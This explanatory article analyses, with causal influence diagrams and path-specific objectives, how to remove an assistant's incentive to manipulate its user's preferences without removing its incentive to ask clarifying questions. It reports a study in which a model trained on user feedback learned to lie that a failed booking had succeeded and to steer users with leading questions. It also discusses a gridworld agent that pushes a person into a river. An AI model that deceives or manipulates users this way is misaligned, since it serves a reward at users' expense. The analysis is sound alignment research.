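# Removing an Assistant's Incentive to Shape Its User While Keeping It Responsive to What the User Says

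## Why can preventing manipulation make an assistant stop listening?

An AI assistant has an incentive to shape its user when its training objective gives a higher score for changing what the user wants, believes or feels than for serving the user as they are. Developers train conversational assistants such as ChatGPT by rewarding some messages over others, and the reward often depends on how a user, or a model standing in for the user, reacts. A message can earn that reward by being useful or by making the user easier to satisfy. One family of proposals removes the reward for manipulation by excluding from the objective any effect that a message has on the score through the user. But an assistant also learns what people want through its effect on them, because it asks a question, they answer, and the answer changes what it does next. Excluding these effects can therefore also remove the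 incentive to ask.

("Incentive" in this literature makes no claim about what goes on inside a system. It describes what an objective rewards, and so what a system that is good at meeting the objective will tend to do.)

### A weekend plan

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a weekend. Based on past requests, the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that the user wants a city trip and a 0.4 probability that they want a hike. A city plan scores 1 if the user wants a city trip, but a hiking plan scores only 0.5 if they want a hike, perhaps because the assistant is worse at planning hikes. A plan of the wrong kind scores 0. Asking any question first lowers the score by 0.05 because it takes the user's time.

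The score depends on the user's *current preference*, meaning what the user wants after the assistant's message, including any change the message caused. This is the ordinary way to score an assistant, since a thumbs-up reflects what the user wants at the end of the conversation.

The assistant can send a plan immediately, ask neutrally whether the user would like a city trip or a hike, or ask a leading question, such as whether the user really wants to spend the weekend in the mud. In this example, the leading question makes every user who preferred a hike prefer a city trip instead.

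| First move | User who wanted a city trip (0.6) | User who wanted a hike (0.4) | Cost of asking | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a city plan at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask the neutral question | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ask the leading question | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

(Sending a hiking plan at once would score 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so an assistant that has to guess should guess the city.)

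Steering outscores the neutral question by 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.20, all of which comes from the hikers. If hiking plans also scored 1, both questions would score 0.95, so the assistant has an incentive to steer only because one kind of user is easier to please. The leading question doesn't have to work on every hiker. If it converts a fraction q of them and the rest still answer honestly, it scores 0.75 + 0.20q, which beats the neutral question for any q above zero.

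The neutral question, for its part, beats acting at once by 0.15. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for a gain of this sort. With h for the conversation so far, a for the question, o for the user's answer, y for the final result and U for its worth to the user, the value of asking is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

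The value of a question is the best expected result after hearing the answer minus the best expected result now. For the neutral question, that is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so asking is worthwhile as long as the act of asking lowers the result by less than 0.20.

If U follows the current preference, though, the same formula gives the leading question a value of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The formula doesn't distinguish between understanding the user and changing the user. This problem can't arise in M R and colleagues' training setup, because their user simulator (a language model that plays the user) answers from a complete description of what it wants, and questions can't alter that description as they might alter a real user's preferences.

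### The conversation as a causal diagram

Both gains pass through the user, and a causal influence diagram of the conversation shows exactly where. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses these graphs of cause and effect to work out what an objective rewards. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent its score and have no outgoing arrows, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and the arrows may never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link because it shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows forward.

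The graph alone contains no numbers, so the modeller gives each non-decision node a function that computes the node's value from the nodes that point into it and a chance term. The agent then supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes.

An intervention forces a node to a chosen value by replacing its function with a constant and leaving all the other functions alone. Arrows into the node no longer have any effect, but arrows out of it still do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecturer forces attendance to some level, putting the lecture online can no longer change who turns up, but it can still help those who watch the recording. One can also ask a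 question that mixes the two choices: how would students do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance dropped to what it would have been with the lecture online? The answer isolates the effect that putting the lecture online has through attendance. Path-specific objectives, which count only an action's effects along chosen causal paths, rely on mixed questions like this one.

The weekend conversation needs five nodes. The first message and the second message are decisions, the score is the utility, and the user's current preference and reply are structure nodes. Six arrows connect them:

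- First message → current preference. A leading question can change what the user wants.
- First message → reply. What the user writes back depends on whether the assistant asked anything, and how it worded the question.
- Current preference → reply. A user who wants a hike will tend to ask for one.
- Reply → second message. This is the information link.
- Current preference → score.
- Second message → score. The plan earns points if it fits.

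The diagram has no arrow from the user's current preference to the assistant's second message because the assistant can't observe it directly. The assistant can learn about the preference only from the user's reply, which is why asking is useful.

The functions follow from the story. Current preference equals the user's original leaning, which enters as chance, unless the first message is the leading question, in which case it equals "city". The reply names the current preference if the assistant asked, and reveals nothing if it didn't. (The 0.05 for asking would need another arrow, straight from first message to score. It doesn't pass through the user, so it is simpler to subtract it by hand. A complete drawing would also link the first message to the second, since the assistant remembers what it wrote, but the example doesn't use that memory.)

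When a diagram contains two decisions, it is harder to say which one an incentive belongs to. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The first is to hold every decision but one to a fixed policy, and the second is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single choice. The weekend example uses the first method. The second message always delivers the plan that the reply asks for, or a city plan if the reply is uninformative, and the analysis concerns the first message. This is a simplification, since real policies adapt to each other.

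Three directed paths now lead from the first message to the score:

1. First message → reply → second message → score.
2. First message → current preference → score.
3. First message → current preference → reply → second message → score.

The neutral question helps through path 1, by getting an informative reply that leads to a better plan. The leading question uses both paths that run through current preference. The converted hiker says "city", receives a city plan and likes it. Every path runs through the user, so if the objective ignored all effects passing through the user, asking a question would only lower the score. An assistant trained on that objective could still use a reply that happened to arrive, because the second message affects the score directly, but it would never have a reason to ask for one.

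### Do messages really move preferences?

The argument depends on the arrow from the first message to the current preference. If nothing an assistant wrote could change what people want, a developer could keep the ordinary objective without worrying about manipulation.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When a chat assistant merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of participants picked one. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade, in the same interface, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than a quarter of those participants reported noticing any bias. The persuasion seems to have changed participants' preferences rather than just made them give in, because those in the persuasion conditions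 chose to keep their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as everyone else, and learning of the persuasion afterwards lowered that rate by only about 5 percentage points.

An assistant can influence people without being told to persuade them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger, both instructed only to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Well over 60 percent had picked the AI before the conversation, so much of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and moved away from the AI. But among participants who had first asked for a human, those who got the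 AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human.

Neither experiment involved an assistant that learned to steer users because steering was rewarded, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users tended to react badly to hearing about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is the leading question from the weekend example, and the model learned it from the reward alone. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what the objective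 rewards but is weaker evidence of how often real people would be fooled.

### What the same arrows carry

Much of what makes an assistant useful depends on the same routes that manipulation uses. Clarifying questions are the plainest case. In an example similar to one in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a user planning a trip asks what to pack. An assistant that answers immediately can only produce a generic checklist, while one that first asks about the destination and season can give a short list that fits. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model can also silently assume a fact instead of asking for it, and that the assumption then affects every later turn and may come to light only in the final answer, if at all.

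An assistant should also adapt to preferences it learns about along the way, which makes it hard to require that it leave the user unchanged. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that a new hiker who has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread on a boot is) has no preference about it to report until someone explains it. In a small study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature. Where they asked for examples, they went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time; for explanations, the figure was 75 percent. So the help worked by changing the user's state. The paper's formal model separates helping from steering by assuming that the user has a target item all along and only becomes aware of more of its features, but in an actual conversation nobody can see the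 target item.

The same difficulty arises when the assistant corrects a user's false belief. A user might ask for a city trip only because they wrongly think the trail is closed. If the assistant mentions that the trail is open, the user may switch to the hike. The message helps by changing what the user believes and then wants, so it acts through the same causal arrow as the leading question.

### The design problem

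Developers already ask assistants to avoid manipulating users while staying responsive to them. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by hiding relevant facts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a "careful balance" between avoiding such steering and working to understand what the user wants, clarify uncertain details and criticise where it helps. A training objective has to rank the options, so it can't leave this balance to judgment as a written rule can.

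Keeping the ordinary objective and adding a penalty for bad influence would require someone to write down which preferences a user ought to end up with. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the environment like these preferences *delicate*, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Filtering the training data is also unreliable. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from training, which helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

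Recommendation feeds have a neater fix. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks, and that might stir up its users because emotional people click more predictably. Their redesign scores each post by the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict, so changing the user's opinions doesn't raise the score. This works because the model of the user exists before the system picks its posts. In the weekend conversation there is no such model yet, and the assistant would get one by asking the user.

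Under the ordinary objective, the leading question scores highest, followed by the neutral question and then acting at once. Acting at once scores highest if the objective ignores everything that passes through the user. The design problem is to find an objective under which the neutral question scores highest and the assistant still has a reason to mention that the trail is open.

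## How does wanting to learn differ from wanting to control?

An assistant can do better either by learning what the user wants or by changing what the user wants. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between what an agent wants to know and what it wants to control.

Value of information and response incentives concern what an agent learns and reacts to, while value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what it would gain by influencing things. Each of these four concepts has a definition in terms of expected utility, which needs numbers, and a graphical criterion, which needs only the arrows of a diagram. Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, proved all four criteria for diagrams with a single decision. The weekend conversation has two, so it is easiest to take one message at a time, starting with the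 second. (Scores from here on leave out the 0.05 cost of asking, which is the same for both questions.)

### Value of information

The value of information of a variable X for a decision D is how much the best achievable expected utility rises if the agent can see X before deciding:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid X \to D] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid X \not\to D]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and the two terms refer to the same model with and without an information link from X to D.

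The user's reply is worth 0.20 after the neutral question, the same as the question. It is worth nothing after the leading question, because every user then wants a city trip and the assistant can send a city plan without reading the reply.

Suppose the leading question converts only a fraction q of the hikers. The assistant then scores 0.80 + 0.20q if it reads the reply and 0.60 + 0.40q if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.20(1 − q). The total gain over acting at once is 0.20 + 0.20q, of which 0.20(1 − q) comes from learning and 0.40q from changing people. The formula from M R and colleagues adds these together, which is why it gave the leading question a value of 0.40 when q was 1.

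The graphical criterion relies on *d-separation*, a rule for telling from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. It looks at paths between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks each node in the middle of a path:

- In a chain, X → W → Y, information passes unless W is known. An example is current preference → reply → second message. Once you know the reply, the preference tells you nothing more about which plan the assistant will send.
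- In a fork, X ← W → Y, information also passes unless W is known. The reply helps predict which plan will score well because both depend on the current preference (reply ← current preference → score).
- In a collider, X → W ← Y, information passes only if W, or something downstream of it, is known. Take the user's original leaning → current preference ← first message. The wording of the question alone says nothing about the original leaning. But suppose you know that the user now wants a city trip. If the question was neutral, they must have wanted one all along, and if it was leading, the probability is still only 0.6.

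A path between two variables is open if information passes through every middle node. If no path is open, the variables are independent whatever functions the modeller chooses, but if any path is open, some choice of functions makes them dependent.

A variable X can have value of information for a decision D if and only if X isn't downstream of D and, given D and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects X to a utility node that D can affect. The user's reply meets this condition for the assistant's second message because the user's current preference affects both the reply and the utility.

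The user's current preference also passes the test, although the assistant can't see it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) interpret value of information for an unseen variable as a reason for the agent to infer it from what it can see. If the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may also have a reason to try to observe the variable more directly, as when a poker player sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

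In a conversation, the user's reply (X) depends on the assistant's first message (D), so it fails the requirement that X not be downstream of D. Letting the assistant see the reply before choosing that message would create a loop. Value of information can therefore explain why an assistant reads a reply, but not why it asks for one.

### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if forcing X to some value x would change the decision in at least one situation. In symbols, there is some x and some setting ε of the chance terms for which

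$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graphical criterion uses the graph left after deleting the information links from observations that fail the value-of-information test, since an optimal policy can ignore those observations. Everitt and colleagues call this graph the *minimal reduction*. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

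The example of a university that predicts applicants' grades shows how this differs from value of information. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school someone attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades, while gender affects none of these. So the predictor doesn't need gender, but race can still affect the prediction through high school. Every optimal predictor may therefore respond to race without seeing it, and telling the predictor an applicant's race would add nothing. If the university hides the high school, race can no longer affect the prediction, but knowing an applicant's race would become useful.

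In the weekend conversation, both the reply and the current preference have directed paths to the second message. After a neutral question, every optimal policy sends a hiking plan to a user who asks for one, because 0.5 is better than 0. The plan therefore responds to the user's preference, which makes the assistant responsive in this framework's sense. After a leading question that works on everyone, the response incentive is gone, because an optimal assistant can ignore the reply and always send a city plan without doing any worse.

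### Value of control

X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function that determines X:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}]$$

The new function g^X replaces the one that determines X, and it may use only the inputs that X already had. X can have value of control exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

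After the neutral question, a wizard who made everyone want a city trip would raise the score from 0.80 to 1. If the assistant hadn't asked anything, a wizard who made users volunteer their preference would raise it from 0.60 to 0.80. Controlling either variable can therefore add 0.20, but the wizard has to control them differently. Fixing the preference at "city" raises the score, but fixing the reply at "city" doesn't, because a reply is useful only if it varies with what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues (2019) similarly note that making a measurement more accurate can have value, but forcing it to a constant has none.

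Value of control does not depend on what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program had no way to cause this. Likewise, the assistant would benefit if the user had wanted a city trip since childhood.

### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence X with its decision and that this influence affects its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy π*, there must be a situation and an alternative decision d such that

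$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

where pa^D is what the agent observes when it decides. On the left, the agent makes its usual decision but X takes the value it would have had under d. This is the kind of mixed question that the lecture example asked about attendance. Side effects, meaning changes that the agent causes but doesn't gain from, don't count.

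An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Suppose the decision is now the first message, and the assistant still follows its fixed policy for the second message, sending whatever plan the reply asks for. The reply meets the criterion because it lies on the path first message → reply → second message → score. The user's current preference also meets it, because it lies on the path first message → current preference → score. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish the variable that an innocent question has to influence from the one that a manipulative question influences. A developer who tried to rule out every possible instrumental control incentive involving the user would also rule out questions.

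The numbers do differ between the cases. For the last two columns below, either the reply or the current preference is set to what it would have been if the assistant had sent a city plan at once, while the actual first message stays in place.

| Available first messages | Best choice | Score | Score with the unasked reply | Score with the unasked preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City plan at once, neutral question | Neutral question | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
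| Those two and the leading question | Leading question | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

(In the bottom right cell, the hikers still want to hike, tell the assistant so and receive a hiking plan worth 0.5.)

The neutral question gains 0.20 through the reply and nothing through the preference, while the leading question gains only through the preference. However, the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive counts any alternative message, so the reply has one in both rows. If converted hikers gave the answer they would have given to the neutral question, they would receive hiking plans they no longer want, and the score would fall from 1.00 to 0.60. The preference has an instrumental control incentive only when the leading question is available.

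Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, compares this concept with a definition of intent by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent that picks one policy over a worse one intends to influence X if the worse policy would have done at least as well had it been guaranteed the same outcome for X. In the weekend example, acting at once would do as well as asking the neutral question if the assistant got the informative reply anyway, so an assistant that asks the neutral question intends to influence the reply. The neutral question would do as well as the leading one if every hiker already wanted a city trip, so an assistant that asks the leading question intends to influence the preference. But Carey shows that intent has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so here too the graph doesn't show the distinction without numbers.

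### Direct and indirect incentives

The instrumental control criterion doesn't use all the information in the arrows. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues divided incentives to intervene on a variable (their name for positive value of control) into direct and indirect ones, depending on whether the benefit passes through the agent's own decision.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to make a user as fit as possible. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system can't measure. Instead, it uses the step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that someone computed from the step count alone.

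Suppose the system could also change something besides its recommendation. Getting the user to exercise more would improve their fitness even if the recommendation stayed the same, so the system has a direct incentive to increase physical activity. Updating the tracker's firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would improve fitness only by improving the recommendation, so that incentive is indirect. Improving the estimate of walking distance would not improve fitness, because the system already has the step count and the estimate adds no information.

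A directed path from X to utility creates a direct incentive if it avoids the decision. A path through the decision creates an indirect incentive if X also has a second path to utility that doesn't follow the arrows all the way and stays open given the agent's observations and decision. This condition ensures that X is relevant to the evidence the agent relies on. For the firmware, the second path is firmware → step count ← physical activity → fitness. Step count is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the system sees the step count. How informative a step count is about someone's activity therefore depends on how good the tracker is. A variable can have both kinds of incentive, and any variable worth controlling has at least one.

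An incentive to observe a variable differs from an incentive to control it. Dirty gym clothes are worth observing because they could reveal exercise that the tracker missed, but getting them dirty in some other way won't make anyone fitter. The reverse is true of the tracker's designer. If the system already knows exactly what firmware the tracker runs, learning about the designer adds nothing, yet a more skilled designer would have built a better tracker.

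At the second message, the user's reply plays the part of the step count. Its only directed path to the score passes through the second message, and the fork through current preference makes it evidence about which plan will score well. The incentive on the reply is therefore indirect, meaning that the assistant benefits only by becoming better informed. Current preference plays the part of physical activity. It has an arrow straight to the score, which makes the incentive direct. (It also has a path to the score through the reply, but this doesn't add an indirect incentive, because the reply blocks the only other path that could satisfy the extra condition.)

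Everitt and colleagues defined the distinction for a single decision, so applying it to the first message requires extending it. If the second message follows a fixed policy, it becomes an ordinary node, and the path reply → second message → score no longer passes through a decision. Taken literally, their definition would then make the incentive on the reply direct, like the one on the preference. A natural extension is to keep treating the second message as a decision and ask whether the path from X to the score passes through any later decision by the same assistant. The reply then affects the score only through a later decision, while the preference can also affect it without one. The diagram therefore separates the neutral question from the leading one, provided it records which nodes are the assistant's own choices.

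An indirect incentive also gives the assistant no reason to extract false answers. Suppose a pushy question got every hiker to say "city" even though they still wanted to hike. They would receive city plans worth 0 to them, and the score would be 0.60, the same as if the assistant had not asked.

This protection holds only if the user's reply doesn't affect the score. Williams and colleagues rewarded their model with simulated users' ratings, and a developer might likewise reward an assistant for a pleased reply. The diagram would then need an arrow from reply to score. The assistant would also have a direct incentive to influence the reply, and it could gain from a pleased reply even if it learned nothing from it.

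### What the arrows can't show

A graphical criterion can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one is present. No choice of functions can produce the incentive without the required path, and when the path exists, some functions would produce it but the actual ones may not. For example, if hiking plans also score 1, leading questions gain nothing over neutral ones, even though the diagram is the same. If hiking plans score 0.99, the incentive to steer returns, but steering gains only 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The criterion gives the same result for this case as for the original one, where steering gains 0.20.

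Everitt and colleagues suspected in 2019 that exact ties like this are rare. Meek had shown that where a graph allows two variables to be dependent, almost all probability distributions make them dependent, and they thought a similar result would probably hold for incentives. Carey still lists this as an open question. Even if it is true, the incentives could be weak or strong.

The criteria also assume that the modeller has drawn the right arrows and that the agent is good at maximising its objective. Even then, Carey and colleagues warn that having no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose users who have been talked into a popular option tend to give clearer answers. An assistant rewarded only for clear answers might then learn to talk people into popular options, even though its objective didn't directly reward changing their preferences.

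Whether a system has an instrumental control incentive can depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a system trained by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, the next state isn't on any path to its utility, so the incentive disappears. The program does the same thing in both cases, so a developer can't make an assistant less manipulative just by finding a diagram with no path through the user.

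### Several decisions

Fixing the policy for the second message let us analyze the first, but the result depends on which policy we choose. Carey shows this with a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. An agent that sets the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. The second dial no longer matters if the agent sets the first to 8, because the lock can't open.

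Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. At a given decision, an incentive may hold for all policies, for all optimal policies, for at least one optimal policy, or for at least one policy of any kind. Each version implies the next.

In the weekend example, these versions again distinguish the preference from the reply. If the leading question is available, every optimal policy starts with it, and the second message can either be based on the reply or always be a city plan. The preference has an instrumental control incentive in both cases, but the reply has one only if the second message is based on it. If the leading question isn't available, every optimal policy asks a neutral question and bases the second message on the reply. The reply then has an instrumental control incentive under every optimal policy, and the preference has none.

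The versions that include suboptimal policies matter during training. If an assistant hasn't yet learned to use replies and always sends a city plan, it gains nothing from an answer, so its first message has no instrumental control incentive on the reply. It has a reason to ask only after it learns to use replies.

Carey proved that the single-decision criteria can still rule out incentives when there are several decisions. The method is to replace every decision except one with a chance node, then apply the criterion to the remaining decision. If this rules out a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive, all four versions of that incentive are absent. If it doesn't, the incentive may still be absent for optimal policies.

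The result for value of information is stronger. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves a criterion for diagrams with several decisions. Within a large class of these diagrams, it settles every case that the graph alone can settle. Its procedure deletes useless information links one at a time, because deleting one can make another useless, and the order doesn't affect the result. A variable that isn't itself a decision can have positive value of information for a decision exactly when its link to that decision remains.

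The diagram has to be *soluble*, meaning that the agent can always find the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier decisions. The five-node weekend diagram isn't soluble, because how the assistant should interpret a reply can depend on how it asked, and it doesn't remember how it asked. Adding an arrow from the first message to the second makes it soluble. The link from the reply then remains after the procedure, which confirms that the reply can have value of information with both decisions left open.

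The theorem doesn't cover the memory arrow itself. Van Merwijk and colleagues explain that the criterion can make remembering a past decision look valuable when it isn't, since an agent that always makes the same choice doesn't need to look it up. For example, an assistant that always opens with the neutral question doesn't need to remember how it opened.

When Carey wrote his thesis, there was no complete criterion for when an observation can be valuable in an insoluble diagram. He showed that it can be in many of the cases earlier methods had left open, but others remained unsettled. These may include an assistant that loses track of how it phrased its earlier questions in a long conversation.

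## What happens if every path through the user is cut?

A developer can remove an assistant's incentive to shape its user by scoring every message as if it had no effect on the user. Farquhar and colleagues worked out how to do this for any part of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, and they tried the method in two simulations. The method removes the incentive to steer, but if it covers everything that passes through the user, it also removes the assistant's reason to ask questions.

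### Delicate and robust state

The method first splits the state of the world into two parts. The *robust* state, S, contains what the designers can safely assign a value to, such as the bandwidth that a recommender's videos use. The *delicate* state, Z, contains what they can't, such as users' preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why a reward might be hard to write. The designers may have no defensible way to rank the outcomes, as with political views, or may not trust themselves to describe the ranking they believe in. A ranking can also be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, then once the agent has rewritten that program, it may no longer penalise the rewriting. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, since rewarding an agent for moving a market price could amount to market manipulation. Sometimes the designers want to separate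 roles, much as a judge may have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

Leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough. At each time step, the agent's action and both parts of the state help determine the next S and Z, so an agent rewarded only for S may still change Z now to improve S later.

Removing the incentive to influence Z makes the agent safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Whether people's preferences are that stable in conversation is an empirical question.

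### Switching off a path

The mathematics comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The problem is to work out how much the drug does apart from its effect through aspirin.

There are two ways to read this question. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. If a doctor gives the patient a set dose of aspirin, the drug works, so it has a *controlled* direct effect. If the patient instead takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its *natural* direct effect is zero.

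Path-specific objectives use the natural version, which lets the held value differ from person to person. In the weekend example, it holds each user's preference at that user's original leaning, whereas a controlled version would hold every user's preference at the same value, either "city" or "hike".

Pearl also points out that removing the headaches a drug causes is different from setting headaches to zero, because people get headaches for other reasons. Removing the drug's headaches means cutting the path from drug to headache. In the same way, cutting the path from an assistant's message to a user's preference still lets the preference change for other reasons, such as the weather or a friend's advice.

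To isolate the effect that travels along chosen paths, Pearl rewrites the function at each node. If an arrow into the node lies on a chosen path, the function receives the actual value from the other end of the arrow. If it doesn't, the function receives the value that would have been there under a reference action. In symbols, the function for node i becomes

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar g),\; u\big)$$

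where g is the set of arrows to keep, pa_i(g) stands for the inputs that arrive along those arrows, pa_i*(ḡ) stands for the values that the remaining inputs would have had under the reference action, and u is the chance terms. The chance terms are the same throughout, so the comparison is between two versions of one situation and not between two different users.

### The objective and why it works

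Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into something an agent can maximise. For a single decision, the steps are:

1. Assume a policy π for everything the agent will do later, so that only the present action is open.
2. Choose a default action ā, which plays the part of Pearl's reference action.
3. Work out Z_ā, the values that the delicate variables would take from now on if the agent took the default action.
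4. For each candidate action a, compute the total utility with the delicate variables held at Z_ā, while the robust state responds to a as usual.
5. Take the action with the highest result.

The quantity in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

with ε again standing for chance. (Strictly, a path-specific effect also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their order.) It is a nested counterfactual, like the mixed question about the lecture: the agent takes action a, but the delicate variables behave as if it had taken ā.

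Holding Z at Z_ā leaves no instrumental control incentive on Z. It amounts to deleting every arrow from the agent's actions to later delicate variables, from the present decision onwards. It also deletes the arrows from the robust state S to later delicate variables, because otherwise the agent could affect Z by changing S first. The remaining graph has no directed path from the action to Z. An instrumental control incentive on Z requires a directed path from the action through Z to utility, so there can't be one. This also follows from the definition. If the action can't affect Z, then Z takes the same value under every action, so replacing its value under one action with its value under another changes nothing.

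This only shows that the incentive is missing from the altered graph, and the graph of the real world still has all its arrows. But an agent maximising the path-specific objective in the real world makes the same choices as an ordinary agent would in the altered graph, so it has the same incentives. Its actions can still change Z, even systematically, but it gains nothing from the change.

Designers can choose which values to hold, within two limits. The values mustn't depend on anything downstream of the action being evaluated, since this would reopen the path. They also mustn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual guarantees that training converges would no longer apply.

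Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had earlier proposed a rule of this kind for a single decision and credited the idea to Chris Olah. Taylor's rule gives the ignored variable the value it would have if the agent drew an action from its own policy, rather than a fixed default. A policy is therefore optimal only if it is a best response to itself, and in some games only a random mixture of actions meets this condition.

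A comment under the post gives an example where such a score is far from the actual result. An agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the output and copies it. The agent gets a point only if the two outputs differ, which never happens. But if the agent chooses by flipping a coin and treats the opponent's output as a separate flip, it will value its own policy at 0.5.

### Barging past a person

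Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment is a small grid in which an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route always works, but most of the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. A person, whose position is the delicate state, is standing on the short route next to a river, and the agent can push them in.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
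| --- | --- | --- |
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the shorter route and collects a reward of 10. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues also computed an "oracle" score that subtracts 11 for pushing the person, so the standard agent scores −1. In a world this simple, a designer could write the penalty into the reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

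The path-specific agent takes the long way and scores 1 on both measures. Its objective fixes the person's position at the moment the agent decides. When the agent considers barging and then taking the short way, its calculation still places the person on the path, so the short way is blocked.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way. It could do this because the held value is updated at each new decision, and by then the accident had already happened and no action could change it. The agent averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the oracle score. An agent that always took the long way would have done worse on the oracle score, since it would have been penalized for its accidents without gaining the benefit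 of the short way.

The agent thus responds to where the person is but has no reason to move or protect them. Even if the agent could pull the person out of the river, its objective wouldn't reward the rescue, because the objective ignores every effect the agent has on the person's position. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, regard such neutrality as an advantage when it applies to people's preferences. An agent with an incentive to preserve preferences would try to prevent even changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

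### A simulated recommender

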